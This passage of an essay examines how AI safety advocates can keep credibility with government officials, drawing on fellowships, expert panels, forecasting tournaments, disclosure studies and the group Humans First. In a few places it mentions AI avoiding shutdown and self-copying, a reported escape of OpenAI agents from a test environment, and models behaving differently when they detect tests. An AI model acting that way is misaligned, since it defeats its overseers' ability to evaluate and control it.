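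The European Commission made Bengio one of the chairs for the detailed code of practice. Britain had already chosen him to lead an international scientific report on AI safety, with a panel of experts nominated by 30 countries, the EU and the UN. Bengio had won computing's highest prize for his work on AI before he began warning about its dangers, so his reputation didn't depend on a movement hiring him for his views. He seems to have been an easy choice for governments that wanted advice on catastrophic risk.

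Britain also changed governing parties when Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024. The new government kept the AI Safety Institute that Sunak had founded, but renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and focused it more on crime and national security. Many of its staff came from the same AI companies and research groups as the Americans. The British parties had never divided over AI safety, so the new ministers had no reason to treat the institute as the other side's project. Even so, by the end of 2025 Labour hadn't introduced a bill containing the binding rules it had promised for the companies developing the most powerful models.

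## What can reduce the loss of credibility, and what it costs

Advocates can change whom they recruit, whom they work with and what they publish. But they can't choose who wins an election, and no hiring policy would have persuaded a president who thinks AI risk is a hoax.

None of the experiments on officials described so far tested a remedy directly. Doberstein's experiments suggest that analysts would trust a group more if it looked less ideological, and Hjort and colleagues found that mayors act on research presented by an association they trust. The case for most remedies rests on calculations about agreement, experiments on people who are not officials, or single cases.

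### Hiring for competence and commitment

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a large scientific society, has placed scientists in the US government since 1973. Its fellowships began with seven people in congressional offices, and nearly 4,000 have taken part since, according to AAAS's *Program History*.

Applicants to the AAAS Science & Technology Policy Fellowships need a doctorate, or a master's degree and three years' experience if they are engineers. The Energy Department's office for energy efficiency and renewable energy, which has hosted fellows, describes a three-stage review that scores applicants in five categories. Four concern ability and achievement, such as scientific background and problem-solving. The fifth is commitment to the fellowship's objectives, which include giving policymakers technical knowledge. Successful applicants also "show a commitment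 to serve society", according to Vanderbilt University School of Medicine's *Time to apply for AAAS Science & Technology Policy Fellowships*.

This is a very mild form of value screening. Someone can want to serve society and hold any view on flavoured cigarettes or AI, so these criteria wouldn't explain why twenty fellows agreed on either. The Scoville Fellowship's *Selection Criteria*, for a programme in peace and security, come closer to screening for conclusions. They describe experience of activism or advocacy as "highly desirable", and people who have campaigned on nuclear weapons usually already hold firm views on them.

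AAAS also has rules to limit outside influence on its fellows. Under *Step 7*, its agreement for applicants, fellows accept that they are responsible to their host office. They may not give special consideration to any sponsor, including AAAS, and they must leave any private-sector job before they start. Critics of the Horizon fellowships worried mainly about the funder's ties to AI companies, so an AI fellowship might reassure them more by adopting rules like these than by changing its interview questions.

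Even good criteria can produce a uniform group if reviewers favour candidates like themselves. AAAS asks current fellows to review applications (*Expectations of STPF Staff*). TechCongress, which places technologists in Congress, tries to limit favouritism by hiding applicants' identities in the first round (*Selection Timeline*). But its reviewers also score applicants' motivations, which can reveal their worldview even when their identities are hidden.

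Even if nobody asks about politics, self-selection will probably give a programme that requires a doctorate mostly Democratic fellows, because American scientists lean Democratic. Government offices have taken AAAS fellows for decades under presidents of both parties, but that is evidence of access rather than credibility.

### Panels chosen by several parties

A group can avoid suspicion about its recruitment by letting others choose its members. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, has an advisory panel chosen this way. Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), each country at the Bletchley summit nominates one member and the UN nominates another. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD made nominations (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

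China, Kenya and the EU each nominated people to the panel, so no single movement's hiring can explain agreement among them. But the panel only advises. Bengio, who was already known for warning about AI, chooses the writers and has the final say on the wording. An official therefore has to consider how he chose the writers as well as how governments chose the panel.

Under the rules, the chair must seek consensus and decide himself if he can't get it. Panel members who still disagree may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. Most disagreements probably never get that far. Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's panel member, said his country objected to the treatment of human rights in early drafts and the writers dealt with this in later ones, according to Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’*.

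This openness limits what the report can include. It makes no policy recommendations, so an advocate who wants governments to license AI developers can cite it only on the risks. Openness also didn't keep every government's support. Bengio said the United States commented on drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to back the final version. It isn't clear whether American officials objected to the content or were just withdrawing from another international project.

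The UN's new AI panel makes disagreement among its members harder to see. In their 2026 preliminary report, its 40 members wrote that "no member endorses every point", but didn't identify who disagreed with what. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, also complain that the panel named its donors but not the amounts or conditions, and published no declarations of members' interests. They ask why catastrophic risk, which some of the best-known members research, features so prominently. They don't allege capture, and one of them sat on the UN body that proposed the panel, so it would be hard to dismiss them as enemies of the panel.

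The US National Academies have a stricter system. A 1997 amendment to the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires them to try to keep their committees fairly balanced and free of relevant conflicts of interest, and to disclose any conflict they can't avoid. They also publish nominees' names and biographies so that the public can object. Their own policy in effect tolerates shared values, since people with strong opinions can serve if other members balance them, but it excludes anyone so committed to a position that they won't consider alternatives.

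How well the system works depends on how well the Academies enforce it. Krimsky and Schwab (2017), in *Conflicts of interest among committee members in the National Academies' genetically engineered crop study*, reported that six of the 20 members had financial conflicts that were not disclosed in the study. The survey by Furnas and colleagues showed that Republicans trust the Academies less than Democrats do, even with the system in place. Republicans' trust might be lower still without it, but nobody has tested this.

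### Working with opponents

If people who disagree about AI risk publish something together, an official has less reason to think that screening produced it. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in 2023, and Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The worried group were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in effective altruism. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. For eight weeks both groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds.

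Both groups' views changed very little. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't think the groups disagreed because they failed to understand each other's arguments.

The participants made progress on what evidence would matter. One of their best questions was whether, by 2030, an independent evaluator would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would change their estimates. Even so, the researchers expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap.

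The groups were much closer on the broader question of how likely severe harm was over the next thousand years. Severe harm included a large fall in population or in people's well-being, as well as extinction. The sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%, so much of their disagreement was about how soon and how completely things would go wrong. An official who heard only from the worried group could easily have missed that.

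In a separate tournament the institute held in 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The result counts against the superforecasters' view of how fast AI would improve, but when the institute later checked the tournament's predictions, neither group was clearly more accurate across all the questions. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, which is fairly close to the demonstration the sceptics had asked for. Asking the same 22 people again would show whether it changed the sceptics' minds.

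The project didn't measure officials' reactions. It was also small, and because the institute picked people for holding opposing views, their average isn't evidence of what experts in general think. Open Philanthropy has funded the institute, so an official who distrusts the movement's money might also distrust the collaboration.

### Claims that officials can test

Government staff who can rerun an evaluation don't have to take the advocates' word for the result. Britain's AI Security Institute released Inspect, its software for testing models, in May 2024, so other governments can run the same tests. That autumn, the institute and its American counterpart tested a version of Claude before Anthropic released it.

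The best evidence that this can work with hostile officials is the administration's interest in Mythos during its court fight with Anthropic. It is only one case, and a danger to banks would get a treasury secretary's attention no matter who reported it.

Tests are less useful for checking the advocates' central claim, because rerunning one shows what a model can do now, and the fear of extinction is mostly about systems that don't exist yet. Models can also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. And whoever designs the tests can leave out the ones a model would pass, just as the institute in the earlier example could leave out four cities.

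Distrust of advocates can also extend to testers. Many people with the skills to do the testing have worked at AI companies, and the White House removed Collin Burns from the American testing centre because he had worked at Anthropic. When the administration told the centre to stop publishing its reviews, members of Congress lost a useful source for checking claims themselves.

### Disclosing funders and affiliations

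Disclosure helps officials judge how much to discount what a group says, so it improves the group's credibility only if they would otherwise suspect something worse than what the group discloses. It doesn't make the group more varied or its funders less powerful.

The earlier example of the flavour ban shows how large that benefit could be. The official was only 28% confident because she thought there was a 5% chance that the institute had chosen all ten experts for their view. Suppose the institute tells her that it chose five for their view and the other five without asking theirs. If she believes this, she can treat the second five as independent evidence, and her confidence rises to 80%. If the institute had chosen all ten for their view, admitting it would lower her confidence to 20%. The groups that screen the most therefore gain the most from silence, so an official should wonder why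 a group won't say how it chose its experts.

Real people may discount research too much because of who funded it. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim and colleagues showed 269 American doctors summaries of fictional drug trials. Doctors were about half as willing to prescribe a drug when the summary named a drug company as the trial's funder as when it named the National Institutes of Health, a government agency. Their willingness fell by a similar amount whether the trial was careful or sloppy.

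Scientists who state their values may also lose credibility with the public. Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Values in environmental research*, found preliminary evidence of this when they asked Americans about a hypothetical scientist assessing BPA, a chemical in some plastics. The effect depended on whether the respondent shared the scientist's values and whether the scientist's conclusion went against those values.

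Disclosure can also change the adviser's behaviour. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had advisers help other people guess the value of coins in a jar. Some advisers earned more if the guesses were too high. When they had to reveal this, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people guessing didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it.

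These participants were doctors, students and members of the public. Officials may be better at judging disclosures, since they see them often, but the analysts in Doberstein's study relied heavily on a name even when they had the text in front of them. An organisation might reasonably fear that revealing a link to effective altruism would reduce trust in it, but it would have to weigh that against what happens if a journalist reveals the link first.

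### Allies from other camps

A group that one party distrusts can look for allies whom that party trusts. Such allies can make the group seem closer to the party's views, but this can backfire if the new ally looks like a front for the group. Humans First, a conservative group that campaigns for stricter rules on AI, ran into this problem in 2026.

In January, two people from the Center for AI Safety incorporated what became Humans First, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. It launched in March as a nonpartisan organisation with a left and a right wing. Amy Kremer ran the right wing. She was a Trump ally who had helped organise the rally before the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol.

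That month David Sacks shared an article in which the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel claimed that people with strong links to effective altruism had set up the group to lure conservatives (NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*). In April Humans First dropped its left wing, and Kremer became its chair. On 18 May more than 60 of Trump's supporters signed its letter asking him to have the most powerful models examined and approved before release. The same day, the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) described the group's origins and asked whether Kremer was the "witting or unwitting conservative face" of the movement.

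Kremer said Humans First had taken no money from Dustin Moskovitz, and that Moskovitz hadn't given to the Center for AI Safety for several years. But the centre had lent Humans First money to get started, and Open Philanthropy had given the centre more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024. Kremer told Transformer that the group hadn't yet repaid the loan, but wouldn't say how large it was. (Transformer disclosed that its own main funder is Coefficient Giving.) Humans First therefore had an indirect link to Moskovitz's money, and outsiders couldn't tell how much it mattered.

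The concern behind the campaign seems genuine. Kremer said she got involved because of stories about chatbots manipulating children. Joe Allen, a conservative writer who helped create the group, worries that technologists want to replace human nature. He has never been convinced that AI will lead to collective ruin. At a protest in New Jersey in July, Transformer found Democrats, Republicans and people unhappy with both parties, few of whom knew much about Humans First.

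Criticism of the group continued after it became openly conservative. Transformer reports that the change may even have intensified the criticism, although the critics were mostly on X and in private conversations in Washington. In *Fake MAGA?*, Berrien attacked the group for using what he called a leftist network to set up protests. Allen left because of the split, and some progressives in New Jersey hesitated to protest with a group they saw as too conservative.

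Humans First later published an "America First AI Policy" platform in October, according to *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026). Kremer had also met members of Congress. Nobody has measured whether Republican officials believed her more than they would have believed the Center for AI Safety, or whether the reports about the group's origins changed their minds.

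The Future of Life Institute was more open about its role in a similar effort. It brought together church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives and progressives in New Orleans and published the resulting Pro-Human AI Declaration itself in March 2026, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*. The meeting was secret, but the declaration had no hidden sponsor for opponents to expose. If Humans First had published the terms of its loan at launch, its critics would have had less to reveal, though some would surely have attacked it anyway.

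Broad alliances also change what officials can infer from support. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that the safety movement's new allies don't necessarily share its most extreme fears. When Steve Bannon and a labour union endorse the same declaration, an official learns that its demands appeal to people with very different aims, but she learns much less about whether AI could cause human extinction, because many signatories want rules for other reasons.

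### What wider recruitment costs

A more varied group will be unanimous less often. In the flavour-ban example, one refusal among ten unscreened experts lowers the official's confidence only slightly, but a minister who dislikes the ban can quote the expert who refused. Haas observed that politicians tend to decide on political grounds when experts disagree, so a group could become more credible and still lose the argument.

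If Cross is right that cohesive groups have more influence, variety in worldview may also reduce a group's influence, although her hypothesis remains largely untested. A charity's staff may also spend more time arguing about whether to work on AI at all and less on the bill they are trying to shape.

Careful selection also takes time. The old vaccine committee took about two years to choose a member. The first full International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025, 14 months after the Bletchley summit, with an interim version in between. A five-person charity with a week to comment on a bill doesn't have time for that, but it could ask two outside critics to read its draft, then publish their objections alongside it.

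A larger organisation could screen its campaigners for shared conviction but hire its analysts without asking whether they already accept its conclusions. Shared conviction is useful in a campaign, and officials expect campaigners to take a side. Credibility matters most for the analysts, because officials rely on them for facts, and hiring them this way would make them more credible. They would also need the right to publish findings that hurt the campaign. Officials might still judge both teams by their shared name and donor.
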